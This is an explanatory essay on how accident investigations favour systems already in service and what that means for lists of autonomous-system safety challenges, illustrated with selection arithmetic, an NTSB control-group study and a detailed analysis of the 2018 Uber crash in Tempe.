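# Why accident investigations teach mostly about systems already in service, and what that means for lists of autonomous-system safety challenges

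## What safety investigations and challenge lists are

After an air crash or a train derailment, many countries send investigators to find out why it happened. The investigators publish a report, and engineers and regulators elsewhere read it to avoid repeating the failure. Safety engineers have learned much of what they know this way. But however skilled the investigators are, the practice is limited because a machine has to be in use before it can have an accident.

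The limit matters most to people who write safety guidance for new kinds of machine. Experts have published lists of the safety problems they expect from driverless cars, crewless ships and other systems that act without a person deciding each step. Some of these systems are already on the roads, but others exist only as designs, and accident records contain almost nothing about them.

### The basic terms

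An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes safety-relevant decisions during operation without a person making each one. A delivery robot that travels along pavements and decides for itself when to cross the road is autonomous, but a remote-controlled toy car is not, because a person steers it throughout.

The line between autonomous and automatic systems is hard to draw, and some specialists have stopped trying. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, called the distinction not useful. They wrote on behalf of the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a British professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club. They explained that the group was interested in any system for which engineers then struggled to make a convincing safety argument. In its later guidance, SASWG (2022) still left "autonomous"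 undefined because it held that people can generally tell whether a specific system is autonomous.

An accident is an event that does harm, such as the delivery robot knocking down a pedestrian and breaking her wrist. An incident is any unwanted safety event, harmful or not, so the term includes that accident and also cases where the robot loses track of its position and stops abruptly on the pavement. (Aviation rules use "incident" more narrowly, for events short of an accident.) A near miss is an incident that could have done harm but did not, such as the robot rolling into the road and a cyclist swerving round it in time.

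Safety incidents usually don't cause serious harm. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, cite more than 2 million reported safety incidents a year in the English National Health Service. Around 50,000 of them, or one in forty, cause moderate to severe harm or death.

A fielded system is one in real use, including in public trials. The delivery robot becomes a fielded system on the first day it runs among ordinary pedestrians, even if its maker calls this a test. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) similarly describes operational use as the stage at which a system's outputs have real-world consequences. Uber's test car had reached that stage when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A novel system has had little or no real use, so it has almost no accident record. A flying version of the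 delivery robot that had never left the test hall would be novel, even if the wheeled version were familiar.

### How an investigation runs

The purpose of a safety investigation is to find the causes of an accident and prevent a recurrence. In the case of the broken wrist, safety investigators would ask why the robot failed to stop and what would make it stop next time. They would leave the question of who pays to a court.

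Winfield and colleagues reduce an investigation to three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what changes would prevent similar events. Because the aim is prevention, investigations are kept separate from blame. In aviation, the authorities may use what they collect in a major investigation only for safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines and hospitals apply the same principle to their internal safety teams, because staff who fear discipline will say less.

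Aviation has the most settled procedure. Its rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The country where the accident happened first notifies the countries that registered the aircraft, oversee its operator, and designed and built it, and each of these may send a representative. Investigators then secure the wreckage and the flight recorders, which automatically log thousands of measurements. They interview witnesses, pilots and maintenance staff, and read the operator's manuals and policies. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final report, if possible, within twelve months. The final report sets out the causes and makes safety recommendations to whoever can act on them, often a manufacturer or a regulator. Investigators generally cannot enforce these recommendations.

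The analysis in the middle is the hardest part. Many investigators use some version of the Swiss cheese model, in which safety depends on several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The delivery robot's software may be poor at recognising people in dark coats. The employee who supervises it remotely may have thirty other robots to watch, and the city may have issued its permit without asking for any tests at night. An investigator who stopped at the software would find a real fault but miss the other two, which would remain after the software was fixed.

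This way of working is thorough, but it depends on having an organisation to examine. A system in service has supervisors, permits, training and workloads. For a system still being designed, most of these are guesses, so even a perfect understanding of its software would leave out much of what investigators normally find.

Winfield and colleagues point out that individual airlines and hospitals also run hundreds or thousands of smaller, less visible investigations a year, each lasting days or weeks, into minor incidents and near misses. One of their examples is a badly specified maintenance procedure that led to a technical fault and a rejected take-off. These local inquiries rarely look beyond one organisation, whereas a national body can also examine the regulator and the dealings between companies.

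### Which accidents investigators take up

Annex 13 defines an aircraft accident as an event in which someone on or near an aircraft in operation is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains major damage or goes missing. The country where an accident happens must investigate it, and must also investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft. Investigators therefore examine nearly all serious accidents in civil aviation, and readers can be fairly sure that their reports cover every large class of airliner crash.

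The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, takes on civil aviation accidents as a matter of course, but US law lets it select which highway accidents to investigate, in cooperation with the state concerned. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and the Board examines a handful of the crashes. These have included several involving partly automated Tesla cars and one involving Uber's test vehicle. Because the Board chooses its highway cases, it can favour new technology, which makes its investigations more useful for studying autonomous systems than a random sample would be. But it can only investigate crashes that have already happened, and a few dozen detailed reports do not show how common each kind of failure is.

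The gap between modes of transport has been wider still in Britain. *Advancing safety in transport through automation*, by the engineering institution IET, notes that rail, air and sea each have an investigation branch but road has had none. The IET wanted the government to create one for road, and warned that many lessons would otherwise be lost as cars become autonomous.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors of incidents involving automated vehicles. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on the roads of Great Britain, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from that purpose. Authorised vehicles are those that have already passed the state's approval scheme. *Green light for self-driving cars*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the minister may appoint inspectors, who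 will have powers to demand information, search premises and compel people to attend interviews.

These inspectors are still only planned, and the official text marks the section on their purpose as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, included a part on incident investigation. Most of the Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, but they are in a different part of the Act. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*, from June 2026, describes zero collisions as an unrealistic expectation.

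Arrangements for investigating accidents are much sparser outside transport and healthcare. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues knew of no framework for investigating accidents with social robots, their term for robots that work among the public in homes, shops and streets. They learned of one accident, in which a security robot in a shopping mall bruised a child's leg, only because a national newspaper reported it. Accident data are poor even for factory robots, which have been in use since the 1960s. A search for "robot" in the US workplace safety agency's accident records, which go back to 1984, returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. A second federal body counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone, so at least one of the two sources is missing many cases.

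### The 2018 challenge list

A challenge list is a published list of safety problems meant to apply to many kinds of autonomous system. It covers problems that could arise in future, whereas an investigation examines one past event. The running example here is SASWG's *Safety-Related Challenges for Autonomous Systems*, which the working group released on 26 January 2018.

Alexander (2018) gave the group's reasons for wanting such a list in its terms of reference, *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*. Alexander argued that current practices and standards did not adequately address autonomous systems, which can bring many new paths to accidents. Alexander also wrote that industries differ in detail but many of the underlying challenges appear similar, so common approaches to the core problems will probably be possible. A general list makes sense only if that is right, because separate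 lists would be better if a ship and a diagnostic program had few problems in common.

SASWG drew up the list to decide what its future guidance should cover. It looked for significant challenges, which it described as those that apply to a range of autonomous systems, are relevant to a range of industries, and are likely to take considerable effort to resolve. These criteria don't include past harm, so a problem can be listed even if it has never caused an accident. That is sensible in a field this young, but it leaves open what other evidence should count.

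*Safety*, a roboticlab.eu wiki page on autonomous vehicles, lists four sources for the SASWG's challenges. The group used experts' opinions on the high-level issues in their industries, a set of modelled example systems with possible uses, an analysis of the control software in autonomous systems, and an analysis of "a small but representative set" of accidents.

The roboticlab.eu wiki page sorts sample challenges by industry. In aviation, controllers give instructions by voice, so an aircraft without a pilot will most likely need a digital channel and new protocols. When satellite navigation fails today, a pilot takes over and navigates by sight. Pilots also get to know their aircraft and notice when something is off, so removing them removes an informal check on the aircraft's condition. For road vehicles, the page lists whether a human driver is ready to take back control at once, how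 to manage software updates that change how a car behaves, and the danger of tuning a system to a simulator instead of to real roads.

The defence entries include the conflict between completing a mission and staying safe. At sea, long distances make communication with operators difficult, and a ship may have to look after itself for long periods with little outside monitoring. It may also meet hostile people or storms it can't sail around.

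Many of these items describe a job that a person does now and that nobody has yet fully handed to a machine. An author could identify them by watching a pilot at work and asking what would happen without one. Other items relate to recent accidents. Driver readiness, for example, was a current concern after a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, which Alexander and colleagues cited as having shown the public one risk of sharing control between a person and a car.

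The same paper, written within weeks of the list, sorts challenges by how hard they look. Some are close to a solution, such as checking that the inputs a system meets in service resemble its training data. Statistical techniques for this exist, but engineers still need to settle how to apply them where safety is at stake. It is unclear how to solve others, such as driver readiness. A few may have no solution, including the interaction of cars from competing manufacturers, which might behave dangerously together even if each is safe when judged alone. The paper cites no road accident of that kind and instead draws a comparison with finance, where simple automatic trading programs have together caused sudden market crashes.

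They also used an invented example, a medical imaging system that reads scans and decides whether a patient gets treatment, gets the all-clear or needs another scan. The system had never harmed a patient, but it let them show in detail where a safety argument would run into difficulty. They said they favoured worked examples over abstract discussion, even when the examples were fictitious and overly simple. They added that solutions for all autonomous systems are rarely practical until engineers have found many for special cases. This is slightly at odds with a list whose entries should apply across systems and industries, but the two are compatible if the list names shared problems and each industry finds its own solutions.

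Accidents were one of four sources, and the only one that required somebody to have used a system and had an accident with it. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, ranks the rigorous analysis of failures among the most critical challenges in managing the risks of these technologies as they spread. But a set of accidents, however well chosen, can represent only the systems that have had accidents, and a challenge list is meant to cover other systems too. It remains unclear what people can learn from past accidents about systems nobody has used yet.

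## How accidents are selected before anyone learns from them

A failure has to pass through many stages before engineers elsewhere can learn from it. Someone must build the machine, put it into service and use it. The machine must fail, and the failure must do harm. Someone must then report the accident, and investigators must take it on and publish what they find. Finally, people who design machines or write guidance must take up the lesson. Each stage is a selection step because some failures drop out there, and published accident reports cover only the failures that got through every stage but the last.

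### Where failures drop out

The earliest selection steps exclude the most systems. A design that is never built cannot have an accident, and a machine that entered service last month has had little time to have one. ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that researches drones for the US aviation regulator, studied drones flying over cities and found little data on their hazards and accidents, even though drones were not new by then. It recommended a risk assessment method that needs little data, for use before the regulator approves an operation.

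Air taxis are small electric aircraft meant to carry four or five people across a city, controlled by a computer or by someone on the ground. In *Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vehicle Design Considerations to Facilitate Future Accident Investigation*, Schuurman, Rattanagraikanakorn and colleagues (2019) asked twelve professional investigators what they expected to cause future air taxi accidents. There were no past air taxi accidents to draw on, so they built a list of possible causes from the most similar aircraft. It combined the ten leading causes of fatal accidents in American light aircraft from 2001 to 2016 with causes from studies of drone mishaps.

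The researchers admitted that the causes of light aircraft accidents would not match those of air taxi accidents. Air taxis have batteries, so the questions about fuel should be about batteries instead, and other questions should cover the automatic control system and the pilot on the ground. These changes are sensible, but a borrowed list still starts from the failures of light aircraft and drones. The researchers had to think up for themselves any failures that air taxis can have but light aircraft and drones can't.

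Once a machine is in use, most of its failures do no harm, and when a pilot or safety driver catches one in time, there is no accident report. *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022) calls an averted tragedy "a non-event".

Harmful failures can also go unreported, or be reported by people who don't recognise what they were. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) describes a sample of 377 reports from open incident databases covering aviation, cars, rail, energy and other sectors. The root causes given in these reports rarely included useful information about the technology involved or how it was developed. The researchers also interviewed eight safety experts, one of whom thought that unknown software-related incidents probably far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers shared this hunch but had no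 clear evidence for it.

The depth of an investigation also varies by industry. Gleirscher and colleagues found more thorough analyses in aerospace, rail, power plants and the process industry than in the car industry, and they attributed the difference to regulation. Their example is Toyota cars that accelerated without the driver intending it. In the first analysis of a fatal crash, investigators blamed floor mats and sticky pedals. NASA experts then tested the control system and ran automated checks on it, without reaching a conclusion. A third team reviewed the code and found likely causes in the software and safety design, which an engineer who read only the first analysis would have missed.

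Accident reports lose more detail when they are published. Even in industries where regulators require a proper analysis of causes, Gleirscher and colleagues found signs that reports in open databases are less informative than those in closed ones. A working group that writes guidance for many industries will usually depend on the open ones.

Past accidents also influence the last step, in which someone takes up the lesson. A study by Madsen and colleagues, summarised by Georgetown University, found that airlines tend to learn from a near miss if it belongs to a recognised category already known to cause accidents. They may waste the information in other near misses. This puts a novel system at a further disadvantage, because it has had no accidents and so has no recognised categories for its near misses.

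### How many reports to expect

Most of these steps fit into one multiplication:

*expected reports = exposure × harmful failures per unit of exposure × share reported × share of those investigated*

Exposure is the amount of use during which a system could fail, such as kilometres driven. It covers the first three steps, since a system that nobody has built, fielded or used has zero exposure. The second term covers failing and doing harm. Publication and take-up would each add another share at the end, but it is simpler here to assume that every investigation ends in a published report.

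In an invented example, Fleet A is a very large fleet of partly automated cars, and Shuttle B is a small driverless shuttle service that has just opened. Someone reports every harmful failure in both. Investigators find the shuttle more interesting, so they investigate half of its accidents and only one in twenty of the fleet's.

| | Fleet A | Shuttle B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per year | 10 billion km | 200,000 km |
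| Harmful failure rate | 1 per 100 million km | 1 per million km |
| Harmful failures per year | 100 | 0.2 |
| Share reported | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those investigated | 5% | 50% |
| Expected reports per year | 5 | 0.1 |

B has 100 times as many accidents per kilometre as A, and each is ten times as likely to be investigated. But A drives 50,000 times as far, so it still produces 50 times as many reports. An engineer who read every report on both would find that about 98% of them were about A.

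More investigators would hardly help. Even if they investigated every one of B's accidents, B would yield only 0.2 reports a year, or one every five years, because it has driven so little. A third system that exists only as a drawing yields no reports, however often it would fail in service.

By the same multiplication, very safe systems produce few reports. In *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US National Academies say accidents can be infrequent, costly and complex, which makes it hard to work back from them to precursors, the warning events that come before an accident. According to a later National Academies report, accidents to large commercial aircraft have become so rare that safety experts now concentrate on precursors instead. Flight Safety Foundation likewise says that aviation's success in preventing accidents is leaving it with fewer to learn from.

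Accident reports are therefore most plentiful for machines that people use heavily and that still fail fairly often, such as light aircraft. Reports are scarcer for airliners, because they are so safe, and for air taxis, because they had not yet entered regular service when Schuurman and colleagues looked for causes. A reader who finds few reports can't tell whether a machine is safe or just rarely used without knowing how much it has been used.

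### The wait for a report

Reports also arrive late. At the rates above, B would on average have its first harmful failure after five years and its first investigated one after ten, and the investigation would take more time. By the time the report came out, the operator may have replaced the sensors and rewritten most of the software.

Timing affected which accidents the SASWG could consider for its list, released in January 2018. Alexander and colleagues cited the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 and the NTSB's report on it, which came out in 2017. Uber's test car killed the pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, about two months after the list's release. If the group had waited a year or two, its small set of accidents might well have been different.

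Rapid growth makes the lag worse. Suppose a company's vehicles drive twice as far each year as the year before, and each investigation takes two years. The published reports then cover accidents from only the first quarter of the kilometres driven so far, and don't yet cover the newest vehicles or places.

Investigation tools also tend to arrive later than the machines being investigated. Schuurman and colleagues point out that flight recorders became mandatory only after 50 years of flight, so investigators of early air accidents had much less evidence. They wanted designers to provide for investigation before air taxis entered service. They also asked their twelve investigators how likely each possible cause was and, separately, how likely an investigator was to be able to prove it. A likely cause that leaves no trace would stay out of the reports even after a full investigation. In one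 of the drone studies they drew on, 31 of 100 mishaps had no determined cause.

### Why accidents need a comparison group

Even a complete file of accidents leaves out the trips on which nothing went wrong. Suppose an analyst studies accidents involving pavement delivery robots and finds that in 80% of them the remote supervisor was watching more than twenty robots. To judge whether this supports a limit on workloads, the analyst also needs to know how many robots supervisors watch on an ordinary day.

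Suppose supervisors were watching more than twenty vehicles in 80% of accidents. The accident file alone can't show whether this heavy workload adds risk, because that depends on how common it is on uneventful trips. If supervisors also have heavy workloads on 80% of uneventful trips, the workload carries no extra risk. If they have them on only 20%, it carries about 16 times the risk. In a million trips with 100 accidents, for example, heavy workloads would account for about 200,000 trips and 80 accidents, or one accident per 2,500 trips, while the remaining 800,000 trips would have 20 accidents, or one per 40,000. If supervisors have heavy workloads on 95% of uneventful trips, the accident rate under heavy workloads is only about a fifth of the rate under light ones.

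(Even the 16-fold difference might have another explanation. Perhaps supervisors are busiest at rush hour, and the crowds are the real problem.)

People often overlook how much time aircraft spend in each phase of flight when they compare incident figures. Flight Safety Foundation describes two sectors of airspace, BLUE and RED. In BLUE, aircraft spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, and 70% of incidents happen during those phases, in proportion to the time spent. In RED, aircraft spend only 10% of their flight time climbing or descending, but 50% of incidents happen then, so an hour of climbing or descending has nine times as many incidents as an hour of level flight. RED therefore has the bigger problem with climbing and descending aircraft, but when presenters ask workshop audiences to pick the worse sector, most people choose BLUE.

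Investigators could fix the problem by also collecting data on uneventful trips. Such comparison cases, called control groups, are rare in studies of mishaps, according to Flying's *Weathers Risk*. The NTSB did use a control group for *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*, which it completed in 2005. General aviation is roughly all civil flying apart from the airlines, and about two thirds of its accidents in cloud and similar conditions are fatal.

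Between August 2003 and April 2004, the Board's investigators collected data on 72 accidents in poor visibility. After each accident, the study's managers also contacted pilots who had landed safely after flying nearby at about the same time, within 30 miles and 30 minutes according to *Flying* magazine. The pilots of 135 uneventful flights agreed to interviews, and the aviation regulator supplied test results and accident histories. According to AIN's *NTSB Studies GA Weather Accidents* (2006), this method identifies how accident flights differ from uneventful ones instead of what accidents have in common.

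Some of the results would be hard to guess from accident files. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), its letter to the regulator, reported no significant difference between the two groups in total flight hours or years as a pilot. But pilots who had started flying at 25 or younger had a significantly lower risk. The Board suspected that this was because many people who learn young intend to fly for a living, so they get regular training and have employers who check on them, and that ageing had little to do with it.

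Pilots with an earlier accident or incident on record were about three times as likely to have a weather accident, even though some of the earlier events had nothing to do with weather. Pilots who had failed knowledge or practical tests were also at higher risk. The Board noted that about 12 of the 60 questions in the private pilot's knowledge test were on weather, so a candidate could get all of them wrong and still pass with 80%.

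The NTSB's four earlier studies of such accidents, published in 1968, 1974, 1976 and 1989, looked only at accident flights. The new study compared accident flights with others, which the NTSB stressed allowed it to generalise to the wider population of pilots and flights at risk. But the pilots in the comparison group had volunteered, and pilots who expect awkward questions may be less willing to talk. Because the NTSB matched flights by place and time, it couldn't measure the effect of the weather itself, which both groups shared. With about 200 flights in all, the study could also have missed a modest effect of flying experience.

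A study like this also requires a system in heavy use. The Board could find two pilots nearby for nearly every one who crashed because thousands of people fly light aircraft. Researchers studying Shuttle B would have plenty of uneventful trips but probably no accidents to compare them with. For a system still in design, they would have no trips or accidents to study.

Most accident lessons in a challenge list have no such comparison behind them. Driver readiness, one of the road items attributed to the SASWG, is an example. A crash report can establish that a driver wasn't ready to take over. To determine how much that adds to the risk, we would also need to know how often drivers are unready on journeys that end safely. I would guess they are unready on a large share of those journeys.

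### How many kinds of accident are still to come

An analyst can at least estimate roughly how incomplete an accident file is by using the Good-Turing method, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed out of their wartime codebreaking. The analyst sorts the accidents into types, counts those that are the only one of their type, and divides by the total number of accidents. The result estimates the chance that the next accident will be of a type not yet on file. If 16 of 40 accidents are the only one of their type, that chance is about 40%.

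For each of the 40 accidents in the file, we can ask whether it would have surprised someone who knew only the other 39. Each of the 16 would have, so the next accident should have about a 16 in 40 chance of being new.

This works only if the next accident comes from the same systems, used in the same way. If the 40 accidents all involved cars on American motorways, the 40% applies to the next accident on an American motorway. It doesn't apply to a crewless ship, or even to the same cars once their owners start using them in snow. The figure also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the accidents. If the only types were "software" and "people", hardly any accident would be one of a kind, but with enough detail every accident could be unique.

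Even so, the estimate is a useful warning against overconfidence. After a group had studied 40 accidents in depth, two in every five further accidents would probably still be of a type new to it, even if no new machines were introduced.

### "Small but representative"

According to the roboticlab.eu page, the SASWG analysed "a small but representative set of accidents". That phrase is hard to defend if taken literally, but the wording is the wiki's, and the group may have meant only a varied selection.

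A set that represents the accidents investigators have written up should consist almost entirely of reports on systems like Fleet A. Ten reports drawn at random from the two invented operators would have about an 82% chance of including none on Shuttle B. If the set is instead meant to represent danger per kilometre, it should give Shuttle B far more space than Fleet A, but there may be no report on Shuttle B to include.

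A small sample can also miss some types of accident, even if it is drawn at random. If a type makes up 5% of all accidents, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of missing it. The sample would need 59 accidents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that type.

Variety is a better aim for a challenge list, because people can draw more items from ten different kinds of accident than from ten rear-end collisions. But a group that picks accidents for variety can't tell from them how common each kind is. It also can't use the Good-Turing estimate, because nearly every accident in its sample will be the only one of its kind.

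Even a dozen accidents can teach a lot if each is studied in detail. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described two strategies organisations use to learn from rare events, one of which is to experience the event more richly. Flight Safety Foundation, which draws on their work, recommends treating a single accident as a detailed story, getting people from different professions to interpret it, and breaking it down into the many small events that made it up.

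The other strategy is to simulate experience by working out what could have happened but didn't. Flight Safety Foundation similarly suggests thinking of each event as one draw from a distribution of possible events. Only this strategy can be applied to a system that nobody has used. A more detailed analysis of the Tesla crash would teach engineers more about drivers and driver assistance, but it wouldn't give them a case involving a crewless ship.

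### Two biases that resemble this selection

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once you know that it happened. It distorts how people interpret accidents on file, after selection has already determined which accidents those are. Even without hindsight bias, investigators would still write 50 times as many reports on Fleet A as on Shuttle B.

Survivorship bias arises when people study only the cases that came through some test and forget those that didn't. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) applies the idea to companies. Managers learn mostly from firms that survived, because those are the ones they can observe. If a risky strategy makes some firms rich and ruins others, managers see the rich ones and conclude that taking risks pays, even if it makes no difference on average.

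Denrell gives students the sillier example that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). Unsuccessful executives brush their teeth too, so nobody would credit toothbrushing for the success. The supervisors with heavy workloads pose the same problem for readers of accident reports, who see only failures where Denrell's managers see only successes.

But survivorship bias can also mislead people about new systems. If ten companies each ran a service like Shuttle B and failures occurred at random, about eight would get through their first year without a harmful failure. The others might close down. Someone looking for good practice among the survivors could easily copy a service 100 times as dangerous per kilometre as Fleet A.

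### Whether a list needs rates at all

A list maker could reasonably object that most of this doesn't matter, since a challenge list isn't a table of risks. To include driver readiness, the list maker needs to know only that an unready driver can contribute to a death. One well-investigated crash is enough to show that, whether or not it was typical and however many others went unreported.

The objection is right about the items that get on to a list, because one accident proves that something can happen, at least in the system that had the accident. The omissions are the problem. Suppose a list omits an item because Shuttle B has operated for a year and no report mentions it. Even at its high failure rate, B had about a 90% chance of producing no reports that year. If it had been as safe per kilometre as Fleet A, the chance would have been 99.9%. Because these chances are so close, the lack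 of reports is very weak evidence of safety.

An accident can therefore justify including an item on a list of safety challenges, but list makers cannot leave an item out just because no accident has happened yet. For example, Schuurman and colleagues describe how European aviation regulators named mid-air collision as the second of three key risk areas for drones, although very few drones had collided with crewed aircraft. The regulators still judged the risk substantial, and drones were growing in number and size.

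An absence of accidents is some evidence of safety when a system has had heavy use and thorough reporting. Even then, the evidence applies only to that system in that use, and the distance a system must travel to show that it is safe can be enormous.

The objection also doesn't account for the need to keep a list short enough to use. The SASWG wanted significant challenges, so it had to choose among all the things that can go wrong, and proving that a problem can happen doesn't help in choosing between two possible problems. Counting reports would put Fleet A's problems far ahead. That ranking would be right for this year, when A has 100 harmful failures and B has 0.2, but people write guidance for new systems because they expect those systems to spread. If B's shuttles ever drove as far as Fleet A at their present failure rate, they would have 10,000 harmful failures a year.

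## Investigation reports: what single cases teach and how far it carries over

Reading one investigation report closely can show exactly how a failure happened, although counting reports is a poor way to rank dangers. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a good first case because investigators had so much evidence. Uber's test car recorded what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted the data, and cameras filmed both the road and the woman in the driver's seat. Macrae ranks the public material on the crash among the most detailed on any failure of an autonomous system.

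### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before ten at night, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was coming towards her. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

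| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
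| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, hard braking held back |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator turns the wheel |

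The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop. The problem was how the software predicted where objects would go. It used an object's label, which suggested a goal (a vehicle in a lane will probably follow the lane), and the object's past positions, which showed how it had been moving. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new.

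Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her sideways movement and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane as a car or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the Volvo's path until it was too late to steer round her. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

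Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking. During the pause, the car checked that the hazard was real, or the operator took over. Uber added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently.

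A rough calculation suggests that removing the pause alone would have achieved little. Uber limited the car's emergency braking to 7 metres per second squared, and let the braking build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. If it had started braking at once, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber let the braking build up four times as fast, which, with immediate braking, would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

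Recognising her earlier would have made a much bigger difference. When Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the car identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to miss her.

The operator could have prevented the crash too. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again with about one second left, and phone records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

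The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

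The NTSB then looked at how Uber ran its tests. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the footage. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

Uber's accident records gave little warning of any of this. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, and pedestrians vandalised it in the other two. The city's ten-year crash history for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. An analyst with all these records would have worried mainly about rear-end collisions.

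Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely came across people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them to handle this. The company therefore knew about the hazard from everyday driving long before there was an accident to investigate.

### Each finding at three levels

Anyone who wants to use these findings elsewhere has to restate them more broadly. The table lists each change Uber made after the crash, followed by two broader versions of it.

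| What went wrong | Fix for that car | Lesson for a class of systems | General maxim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of label erased past positions | Keep past positions when the label changes | Any system that labels and tracks moving objects should keep their measured movement when a label changes | Perceive the surroundings reliably |
| The car held back braking without telling the operator | Remove the pause, and brake even if only to soften the impact | A system that relies on a person in emergencies should alert that person as soon as it detects one, and meanwhile do what it can | Fail safely |
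| The operator watched her phone and nobody checked | Add a second operator and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away | Where people watch for rare failures, someone should measure how well they watch | Keep a human in the loop |
| Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Change the radar frequency, rank the brake commands and leave Volvo's system on | Before disabling an older protection, show that the new system can do everything the old one did | Use several layers of defence |
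| Nobody had safety as their main job | Set up a separate safety department | A company that tests on the public should have safety staff who are independent of the test programme | Build a good safety culture |

We lose most of the evidence that a fix works when we generalize it from one system to a whole class. Uber could replay the Tempe crash with its new software, but nobody can replay it with a crewless ship. Even for Uber's own car, some of the evidence was limited. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph the car would have to react to objects much further away, and false alarms might be more common.

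Generalizing from a class of systems to a maxim drops the mechanism, so the advice no longer helps engineers choose between designs. Uber's engineers could have agreed with every maxim in the table and still built the same car. They already had a human in the loop, and "fail safely" doesn't settle whether to keep the pause before braking, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash and late braking can kill a pedestrian.

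A reader who skips to an investigation's recommendations can also miss the mechanism behind the crash. The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They call for safety plans, expert review of applications to test, and a complete safety management system at Uber. None mentions labels or past positions, probably because Uber had already changed the software. But other companies could have had the same flaw, and their engineers would have had to read well into the factual part of the report to learn about it.

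### Three tests for a generic lesson

A generic lesson is a finding from one failure, stated so that it applies to other systems and says to which. The Tempe table suggests three tests for telling a generic lesson from a maxim:

- **Mechanism:** does it say how the failure leads to harm, in enough detail for an engineer to look for the same thing elsewhere?
- **Scope:** does it say which systems it covers, and so which it leaves out?
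- **Decision:** is there at least one design choice that someone would make differently after reading it?

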